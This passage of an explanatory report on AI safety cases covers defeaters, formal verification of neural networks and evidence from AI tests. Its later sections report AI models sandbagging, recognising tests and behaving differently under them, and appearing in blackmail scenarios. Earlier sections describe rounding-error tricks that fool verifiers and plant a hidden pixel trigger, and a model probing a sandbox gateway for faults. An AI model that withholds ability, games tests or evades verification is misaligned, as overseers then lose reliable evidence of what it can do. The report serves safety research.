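Other worrying facts about the Nimrod were known. The aircraft had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had grown used to them. FlightGlobal reported that flight tests of another version of the Nimrod in the mid-1980s had identified a risk of fuel reaching a hot pipe, and that the RAF had taken no corrective action on the fleet that included XV230. The aircraft were also ageing, and the RAF was flying them more intensively than before.

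The review process made it easy to leave the assumption unquestioned. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems misled the project team and QinetiQ into thinking it had finished its work on the safety case. Haddon-Cave recounts that officials signed the case off during a PowerPoint session. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also found that auditors of military safety cases tended to pay more attention to whether people had followed the process than to whether the argument was good.

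### Confirmation bias and the reply to it

Haddon-Cave described many military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies, because their authors argued that a system was safe and did not examine why it might be unsafe. Leveson argued more generally in 2011 that the task of showing a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to read ambiguous evidence the same way. An engineer given that task will look for signs of safety, whereas hazard analysis starts from the question of how the system could cause harm.

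Barrett and colleagues accept that this danger applies to AI developers. Even an honest developer who hopes to show that a model can't help hackers might choose test tasks that are unlikely to reveal the dangerous ability. In their checklist, a team notices that the task it first chose was particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one. A model that fails very hard tasks may still help an attacker with easier ones.

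Barrett and colleagues propose that the developer make the strongest honest case for safety while other people try to break it, as a defence lawyer and a prosecutor argue opposite sides in court. The developer's own team looks for defeaters first, followed by experts elsewhere in the company and then outsiders. The developer revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues expect the opposing biases to cancel out, or at least to correct each other substantially.

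The main evidence offered is a review of a missile defence system, in which external reviewers found that the system was vulnerable to an inadvertent launch. Someone involved in the work attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This is one practitioner's account, with no comparison group.

The Nimrod case went wrong even though it had an independent adviser. A prosecutor can demand evidence and put the case to a judge, but an outside reviewer who depends on the developer for access to the model and its test results has much less power. The division of labour is therefore a good reply to Leveson only if the challengers can see the evidence and have enough time and authority to act on what they find.

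Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk and stop assuming safety. He also recommended giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. This would probably do more than the new name, because operators know things about a system that its designers do not, while a developer under pressure to release a product can write a one-sided risk case as easily as a one-sided safety case.

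### Building a case out of doubts

Eliminative argumentation builds a whole case by elimination, as an exact defeater does for a single claim. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, based their version on the principle that confidence in a claim grows as people identify and eliminate reasons for doubting it. They sort defeaters into three kinds, which for the claim "this model cannot help a novice attack a power grid" might look like this:

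| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | In a trial, a novice used the model to break into a replica of a grid's control system |
| Undermining | A premise or piece of evidence | The testers recorded some successful attempts as failures |
| Undercutting | The inference from the premises to the claim | The model failed the tests, but it had no web browser, and attackers would give it one |

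Undercutting defeaters are the easiest to overlook because every statement in the original argument can be true, so a reviewer who only checks facts will not find them.

Goodenough and colleagues propose measuring confidence by how many of the identified defeaters the author has eliminated. They call this measure Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon. An author who has ruled out eight of ten defeaters has a better-supported claim than one who has ruled out three of the same ten. But the score doesn't account for defeaters that nobody has listed, so an author could get a perfect score by listing only easy ones. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ever identify every defeater or every hazard.

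Bloomfield and Rushby cite Millet and colleagues, who report applying the method successfully to real systems, including the machinery that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Engineers there could derive possible failures from a detailed design, whereas the developer of a large language model has much less information to derive them from.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence in a claim or only restore it to its earlier level. Ordinary probability theory suggests that the answer depends on whether the assessor had already allowed for the doubt. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a defeater is true, and the claim is 50% likely if the defeater is true and 95% likely if it is false. An assessor who allows for this starts with a confidence of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 86%, and refuting the defeater raises it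 to 95%. An assessor who had never thought of the defeater might have started at 95%, dropped to 86% on hearing of it, and returned to 95% once someone refuted it. The second assessor ends no more confident than before, but has a better reason for that confidence.

### Recording and ranking defeaters

A large case can gather many defeaters, and their value to later reviewers depends on the records. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and drew out 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. They turned these into a form built around six questions:

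- What part of the case does the defeater challenge?
- Why does it matter, and what does it assume?
- Who found it, and with what expertise or software?
- When does it arise?
- Where in the system does it apply?
- How will the developer monitor or mitigate it, and what risk will remain?

Each card also has a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. In one of their examples, a drone combines several sensors to detect other aircraft, and the safety argument assumed that this would make detection more reliable. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify the errors they share. This is far more useful to reviewers than a note that the sensors might fail. Gohar and colleagues complain that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work".

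They have demonstrated the form on two systems but not yet tested it with users. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer fills the case with minor doubts and leaves out or misclassifies the serious ones. The cards make this easier to spot afterwards but do not prevent it.

Every defeater needs an answer before the case is complete, but a team with limited time has to choose where to start. Barrett and colleagues put defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument first, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the argument or the system. They rank the rest with the formula

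score = (*w*<sub>P</sub> × probability + *w*<sub>I</sub> × impact) / (*w*<sub>E</sub> × effort).

Here, probability is the chance that the defeater is true, impact is the rise in confidence in the top claim if someone refutes the defeater, and effort is the work needed to settle it. All three range from 0 to 1, and the team chooses each weight *w*.

They try it on two defeaters with invented values and all weights set to 1. The doubt about detecting attacks within a day has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so it scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6, or 1.38. The other doubt is that managers under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Its values are 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8, so it scores 0.85. The team should therefore investigate detection first.

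Barrett and colleagues point out that the impact values are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, so the choice of weights has a large effect. Adding the two quantities can also rank a likely but trivial defeater above an unlikely but serious one. For example, if both need an effort of 0.6, a trivial defeater with a probability of 0.75 and an impact of 0.01 scores 1.27, while a serious one with a probability of 0.2 and an impact of 0.5 scores 1.17. Multiplying probability by impact instead of adding them would put the serious one far ahead, at 0.17 against about 0.01. A team that uses the formula should at least check whether the order changes under other weights.

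### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read a long safety case and suggest defeaters quickly and cheaply. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four existing cases from healthcare, cars and computing. The models reviewed each case on four criteria, one of which was to criticise the argument and find defeaters. Three styles of prompt, with five runs of each combination, produced 960 reviews, which a human assessor then rated.

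The models found some real gaps. In the case for a medical infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 identified that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no evidence or argument beneath it, and it suggested what evidence to add. A reviewer who checked the Nimrod's hazard list in the same way would have flagged H73. But the models sometimes missed every undeveloped claim in a case. They also reported gaps that didn't exist. Two claims in the infusion pump case shared a label, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked support when only one did.

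Prompts with step-by-step instructions produced better reviews than a bare request. With these prompts, the models' criticisms of the arguments still scored between 2.7 and 3.55 for usefulness, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The four models also disagreed about how good the cases were. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for the level expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Yu and colleagues concluded that the models can assist human reviewers but not replace them.

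These models are much weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The study also had no list of the true flaws in each case, so it could not measure what share of them the models found. A better test would plant known flaws in a safety case, including the removal of a listed hazard, and count how many the models find.

Barrett and colleagues used language models for a different purpose, to estimate how likely known defeaters are to be true. They asked 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini for a probability, showed them a summary of the answers, and repeated this for up to five rounds. For eight defeaters to the cyber template, the average estimates were between 62% and 73%, except for the possibility that a model schemes to get around fine-tuning, which averaged 19%. The results varied little when the whole procedure was repeated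 ten times.

That consistency shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it is weak evidence that the figures are right, because 50 copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes. In a trial on 100 forecasting questions, the method's probabilities matched actual outcomes better than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. The figures for the eight defeaters can't yet be checked in the same way, because nobody knows how many of the defeaters are true.

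## Using formal verification and stating what it assumes

Testing can show that a premise is false, but it rarely shows beyond doubt that one is true, because even a million successful tests don't guarantee the result for the next input. Formal verification can remove that doubt for some premises. It is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a program or model satisfies a specification, which is a precise written statement of how it must behave. The proof covers every input the specification mentions.

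The proof shows only that the program agrees with the specification. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, lists four claims that all have to be true before a system does what its customer wants:

1. The requirements capture what the customer wants.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions.
4. The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

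Engineers can state claims 3 and 4 in a formal language and prove them, because each is about how one document relates to another, counting a program as a document. Claims 1 and 2 are about how a document relates to people's intentions and to the world, which no proof can settle. The computer scientist Cliff Jones, quoted by Bloomfield and Rushby, held that mathematics cannot decide whether a specification "actually does something useful".

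### Where a proof enters the case

Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from the internet. A small gateway program handles the model's network requests, and the developer proves that it forwards them only to addresses on an approved list.

In Assurance 2.0, this proof is evidence for a single claim, that the gateway's source code satisfies its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the proof itself outside the safety case, which records only the result and the reasons to trust the method. But the developer needs a broader claim, that the model cannot attack outside computers during the tests. To get there, the author has to add four side-claims:

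| Side-claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The specification expresses safety | An approved address belongs to a public service that will run anyone's code |
| The model of the world is accurate | The computer has a wireless card that bypasses the gateway |
| The verified program is the deployed one | An engineer edited the gateway after the proof |
| The tools and hardware behave | The proof checker has a bug, or a memory fault corrupts the approved list |

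If there is a wireless card, the proof is still correct and the gateway does what it should, but the claim about outside computers is no longer supported.

The record of aviation suggests that the side-claims about requirements deserve the most attention. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. Engineers do this verification mostly with code reviews, automated analysis and testing, and very little formal proof. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures that did happen to the requirements. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor would feed false data to a flight-control function called MCAS, so a proof that the software met its requirements would not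 have helped.

Formal verification has succeeded in aviation, but AI developers can't count on the same success, because nobody understands in detail how a learned model works. They can still prove some things about such a model.

### Verifying a small network

A neural network is a long calculation with fixed numbers, called parameters or weights. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the output has some property for every input in some region.

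Take a network that decides whether a photograph shows a stop sign. To keep the arithmetic short, its only input is *x*, the change in brightness of one particular photograph, from −1 (much darker) to 1 (much brighter). It has two hidden neurons, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, each of which turns negative numbers into zero:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = 1.5 − *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>

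The output *y* is the score for "stop sign" minus the best score for any other label, so the network gives the right answer when *y* is above zero. The verification goes as follows:

1. Choose the input region, here −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 1.
2. State the property, here that *y* > 0 everywhere in the region.
3. Work out bounds on each neuron in turn. Both *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5. The lower bound is negative, so this proves nothing. It doesn't refute the property either, because *h*<sub>1</sub> is 1 only when *x* = 1, and *h*<sub>2</sub> is 1 only when *x* = −1.
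4. Split the region and try again. If *x* ≥ 0, then *h*<sub>2</sub> = 0 and *y* is at least 0.5. If *x* ≤ 0, then *h*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *y* is again at least 0.5. The property is true.

If the constant were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the property would be false, since *x* = 1 gives *y* = −0.1. A tester who tried only −0.5, 0 and 0.5 would not have found the failure.

Real verifiers use the same procedure with tighter bounds. Given enough time, a complete verifier keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete one may stop early and return "unknown". Each neuron that can be on or off in the region can double the number of cases, so fifty such neurons could produce 2<sup>50</sup> cases, or about a million billion.

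### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, where solving a problem means either proving the property or finding a counterexample. The participants voted on which sets of problems to include, so the percentage says little about networks in general. Six of the sets show the range:

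| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the turns it advises | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions come close enough to respecting the grid's limits | 68 of 69 |
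| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every colour value | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the image | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to one, some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |

The aircraft problems once took verifiers between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers were far harder for the winning tool than a classifier about two thousand times larger. They had the same basic architecture as large language models but only two or three layers, although their designers had removed the problems that were easy to prove.

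The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to language model safety. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns the sentence into thirty numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that reads those numbers. To define the input region, the designers generated paraphrases of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the resulting numbers. A paraphrase they did not generate may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Even inside the boxes, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties.

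None of this comes close to proving C2.1, the claim that a model gives no uplift to attackers who use conventional methods. Large language models often have hundreds of billions of parameters, and even a verifier fast enough to handle them could not prove C2.1, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "uplift". For now, a developer can use proofs more easily for small components around the model, such as the gateway, than for the model's own abilities.

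### Checking the verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner did so once, the fourth-placed NeuralSAT 94 times, and a new tool called Agate 955 times. Agate's total was partly due to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. A developer who describes a system as "formally verified" in a safety case should therefore name the tool and give its record.

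Ladner and colleagues count a reported proof as wrong only if another tool produces a real counterexample, so some errors can go uncounted. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. This may be a real advance, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and it proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, compared with the winner's 127. The transformer problems can't establish whether ACT's proofs are valid, because their designers filtered out most cases with counterexamples and warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

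The competition's designers know the answers to some of its problems in advance. One set of these consists of 100 logic puzzles written as neural networks, and half of the puzzles have a solution. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple got 14 of the 100 wrong.

A better remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much smaller program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* and proved that it is sound. Reviewers then have to trust the small checker and the system that verified it, but not the large verifier. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

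### Attacks that exploit rounding

A correct proof about a neural network may not hold for the network as it runs, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic and computers round. A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10<sup>17</sup> gives 10<sup>17</sup> again. The order of operations can therefore change the result, so that 10<sup>17</sup> + 1 − 10<sup>17</sup> gives 0, while 10<sup>17</sup> − 10<sup>17</sup> + 1 gives 1.

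Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that a network misclassifies even though a complete verifier had ruled this out. They used two small image classifiers and the verifier MIPVerify. They took an image that MIPVerify had certified as robust and dimmed it until it was only just robust according to the verifier. They then found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and added tiny random changes until rounding errors made the network misclassify the image.

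They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of carrying out the network's calculations on ordinary and graphics processors. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases. The results varied widely by method, with one fast method accounting for 32 of the successes and another for only 8. Jia and Rinard searched for images at the very edge of what the verifier accepted, as an attacker would, so these figures do not mean that a quarter of verified images are unsafe.

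The networks had ordinary weights. The error came from a mismatch between the verifier's arithmetic and the running network's. An incomplete verifier called CROWN resisted this attack because its looser bounds left a margin. It proved 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits robust, but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard defeated it too once they could design the network themselves.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also designed the network, building a switch around a sum like the one above. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the solver inside MIPVerify adds in a different order and gets 0, so it never checks what the network does when the switch is on. They tested 8,500 versions with three solvers, and the verifier missed the problem every time. Because the huge weights would look suspicious, they also tried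 spreading them over 20 or 50 layers as products of ordinary-looking numbers, and this also fooled the verifier nearly every time.

They then attached the switch to a working classifier of handwritten digits. The combined network passed verification exactly as the original had, but anyone could trigger its hidden behaviour by brightening the top-left pixel. This matters for safety cases because developers have an interest in passing and often supply both the network and the software that runs it.

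Zombori and colleagues found that slightly changing the weights at random defeats their attack, but they expect other attacks to be possible. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, to leave a margin for error, gives no guarantee, because the error can be much larger for some networks. They see more promise in verifiers that round every bound in the cautious direction and state which implementations the result covers, or in networks whose values are so coarse that no rounding errors occur.

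More recent work brings the proof closer to the running program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural network code in C, with known answers, for testing tools that verify the code and its rounding. Slides by the car parts maker Continental (2026) describe a verifier that allows for different orders of addition. Without such a tool, an author who writes "the verified network is the deployed network" should at least specify the numerical precision, software library and processor type.

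### Bugs in verified software

Ordinary verified software has also failed at the limits of what its proofs cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that run across several computers and come with machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

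Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system, in the specifications, and in the verification tools. They therefore came from false side-claims rather than from the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. A developer who has a proof should therefore concentrate testing where the verified part meets everything else.

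### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to make proof the centre of AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) call their family of proposals guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

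The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the yearly chance of a given harm. ARIA, a British research funding agency, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea.

The power-grid problems in the 2026 competition are a small example of this arrangement. A network predicts how to run a grid, a set of equations represents the physics, and the specification limits power flows and voltages. The verifier has to show that no electricity demand within a certain range would lead to a serious violation of those limits. But the designers acknowledge that the changes in demand they allow for do not exactly match physical laws, so a proof with no errors can still describe a slightly different grid from the real one.

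Andrew Dickson objects to the whole programme on similar grounds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as our model of it is accurate. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, nobody has a model of the human body that could support a strong guarantee, and nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. He does not expect advanced AI to remove these obstacles soon.

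Supporters can reply that a world model can be inexact as long as its range of outcomes is wide enough to include the true one, just as a bridge engineer assumes a heavier load than any lorry will impose. This reply is convincing where people know the worst case. It works fairly well for the sandbox gateway, because computers follow exact instructions and the developer can remove the wireless card. For a new disease, a range wide enough to be safe would probably include catastrophe, so the verifier would reject almost every action. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks more promising for confined tasks in engineered surroundings than for an assistant that talks to the public.

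Bloomfield and Rushby are more sympathetic. They consider the proposal an exception among AI safety plans, most of which depend on weak methods such as asking testers to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the model. But they find that it includes only three of the eight steps in their account of how engineers build critical systems: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system. It omits, or at best leaves implicit, hazard analysis, the check that the requirements deal with every hazard, and the overall safety case. In their experience, these steps most often go wrong.

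Verifiers are also far from ready for the largest models. Even for a small network, engineers would have to combine the verifier's result with a proof about the world. They might do this by writing the network into a proof assistant such as Lean, but Daggitt (2026) explains that this fails in practice because just writing down the network can crash the proof assistant. Engineers can instead check the network with an outside verifier and import the result, but then they have to trust the connection between the verifier and the proof assistant.

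### AI-written proofs

Proofs used to take so much work that few developers could consider them, but language models are changing this. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs that provably satisfy them. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny (a programming language designed for verification), 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. For verification alone in Dafny, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These results date from September 2025, and newer models are much stronger.

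AI can also write the verifiers. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to create Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers.

A reviewer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a proof checker verifies each step regardless of who wrote it. But the checker doesn't check whether the specification describes what people actually want. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and is easier to prove correct than a real sorting program. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This kind of omission is easy to spot in a specification for sorting, but much harder to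 spot in one for a power grid or a sandbox.

Bursuc and colleagues found that giving the models an ordinary English description as well as the formal specification made no significant difference. The models could therefore do the work without being told what the program was for. This helps if the specification is right, but if it is wrong, an easily produced proof gets the developer to the wrong program sooner. People still have to check that the specification describes what they want and that the other three side-claims are true.

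### From a proof to a probability

Someone who has to decide whether to use a system usually wants to know how likely it is to fail. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby connect this with proof through the idea of software that is "possibly perfect". Perfect software has no faults that could cause the failure in question, so it never fails in that way. An assessor can't be sure that a program is perfect but can judge how likely it is. Then

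chance of failure = chance of imperfection × chance of failure if imperfect.

This is the bound from the beginning of the report, *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *q*, with *p* = 0. Assessors usually know only upper limits for 1 − *c* and *q*, and multiplying these limits gives an upper limit on the chance of failure.

"Perfect" here means that all four of Rushby's claims are true, so a proof alone does not make the chance of imperfection zero. Suppose an assessor of the sandbox gateway gives these chances that each side-claim is false:

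- specification: 5%
- model of the world: 3%
- verified program is the deployed one: 1%
- tools and hardware: 1%

The chance that at least one assumption is false is no more than the sum of their individual chances of being false, 10%. Suppose the assessor also concludes from statistical testing of the whole sandbox that, if there is a fault, at most one forbidden request in 1,000 gets out. The chance that a given forbidden request gets out is then at most 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000.

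Perfect tools and hardware would lower the limit only to 0.9 in 10,000, while halving the doubt about the specification would lower it to 0.75 in 10,000.

Suppose a reviewer discovers that an engineer edited the gateway after the proof. The proof is then about a program that is no longer running, so the assessor may have to treat imperfection as certain. If the testers used the edited version, the limit rises tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. If they used the old version, the assessor has also lost the evidence for the second factor and can't state a limit.

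Rushby uses the same trade-off to explain how regulators could require less testing. Early regulators of nuclear protection systems in effect assumed that the software was faulty and demanded enough random testing to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted a 90% chance that it was perfect, they could have reached the same figure by testing for 1 in 100, which takes far less work. He warns that a full treatment has to justify estimating the chance of a fault separately from the failure rate if there is one. A careless team, for example, may be more likely to leave a fault and also likely to leave a worse one, so multiplying two average figures would understate the risk.

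Possible perfection makes the biggest difference over long use. The chance that a system survives *n* demands without failing is

*P*<sub>perfect</sub> + (1 − *P*<sub>perfect</sub>) × (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *f* is the chance of failure on each demand if the system is imperfect. With the figures for the gateway, the chance of surviving 10,000 forbidden requests is about 90%, and it stays there however many more there are. A system that simply had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time would survive that many with a probability of only 37%. Rushby thinks this helps to explain how regulators can reasonably certify aircraft for millions of flights that nobody could test in advance. But if they certify ten types of aircraft with 90% confidence in each, they should expect one of them to have faults, so they also need evidence from experience in service.

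The formula assumes that demands arrive at random, as they roughly do for a nuclear protection system, but a capable model trying to get out of its sandbox would not send requests at random. If it can search for a fault as Jia and Rinard did, the chance of failure given a fault may be close to 100%, even if random tests rarely trigger the fault. The limit for the gateway is then about 10%, the assessor's doubt about the four side-claims.

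## Weighing the evidence for each premise

Developers can prove few of the premises in an AI safety case. For the others they have test results, expert opinion and records of past use, and an assessor has to decide how strongly these support each premise. Assurance 2.0 then treats well-supported premises as true, so if the assessor overrates the evidence for a false premise, the argument will rest on it.

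### From a test result to a claim about ability

The model solved 3 of 40 tasks in the hacking tests, but the useful claim is that it cannot help attackers.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap between the two with a Second World War example. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that these figures came only from planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the engines needed the armour. The counts were correct, but the first conclusion relied on the unstated premise that damage to the surviving planes was typical of all damage.

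The step from the hacking score to the model's ability also relies on premises:

- The tests resemble deployment. The tasks call for the skills that real attacks need, and the model has the tools that attackers would give it.
- The score reflects the model's full ability. The testers drew that ability out, and the model did not withhold it.

In Assurance 2.0 these are side-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, calculate confidence in the useful claim as

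*P*(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in the side-claim,

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose an assessor would be 95% confident that the model lacks the ability if both side-claims were true, and is 80% confident that they are. The result is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. If a reviewer then shows that the testers gave the model no tools, the second factor falls to zero, and the test no longer supports the claim.

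An alarming test result depends on the same premises as a reassuring one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people as targets. That doubt is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a low score on the same test.

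### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell them apart. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. They scored the models by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

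Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may not match any developer's traffic.

Models seldom mention that they have noticed a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models. For every model, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test. The classifier may have partly relied on differences in style between the two sets of prompts, but given these results, a model's silence about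 a test is still weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning being tested had little effect on what reasoning models did.

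Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 show why it is hard to settle whether a model behaves better when tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples. In 14%, it recognised a test of alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. It took fewer covert actions when it mentioned such a test, but differences between the test scenarios explained this pattern. Apollo Research still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

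Some testers have declined to draw conclusions from their results. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. Claude Haiku 4.5 had often said that it recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar passage about Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in that model, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the tests would provide much evidence.

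### Models that withhold ability

Most of these findings concern how models behave. An inability argument depends more on whether a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. To sandbag, a model must recognise the test, have some reason to score badly, and have the skill to do so undetected.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can underperform selectively when instructed to, and that some have done so as part of spontaneous scheming. It also describes a check that psychologists use on patients who may be faking a disability. A patient who can't answer multiple-choice questions should score at about chance, so one who scores far below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer right. But when the small language models in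 this work were told to underperform, they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so the check would miss that kind of sandbagging.

A low score is also hard to interpret because sandbagging means doing worse than one can, and testers may not know how well the model can do. *Propensities Please* (2026) compares scores on two versions of data-analysis questions, one plain and one with a note saying that the model has answered 10 questions correctly so far and that developers will remove dangerous abilities from any model that gets more than 10 right. A lower score with the note would suggest sandbagging. But a model that thought the plain version was a test of dangerous abilities might underperform on both.

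Researchers also practise on "password-locked" models, which they train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They have recovered hidden abilities by training these models further or adding random noise to them. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity are less dependable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that they generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers still need access to models' internals, because they can't rely on a model to say when it recognises a test.

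Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in use inside the company. But it found the model unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks unnoticed, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If monitoring is less likely to catch sandbagging, finding none is weaker evidence that there was none.

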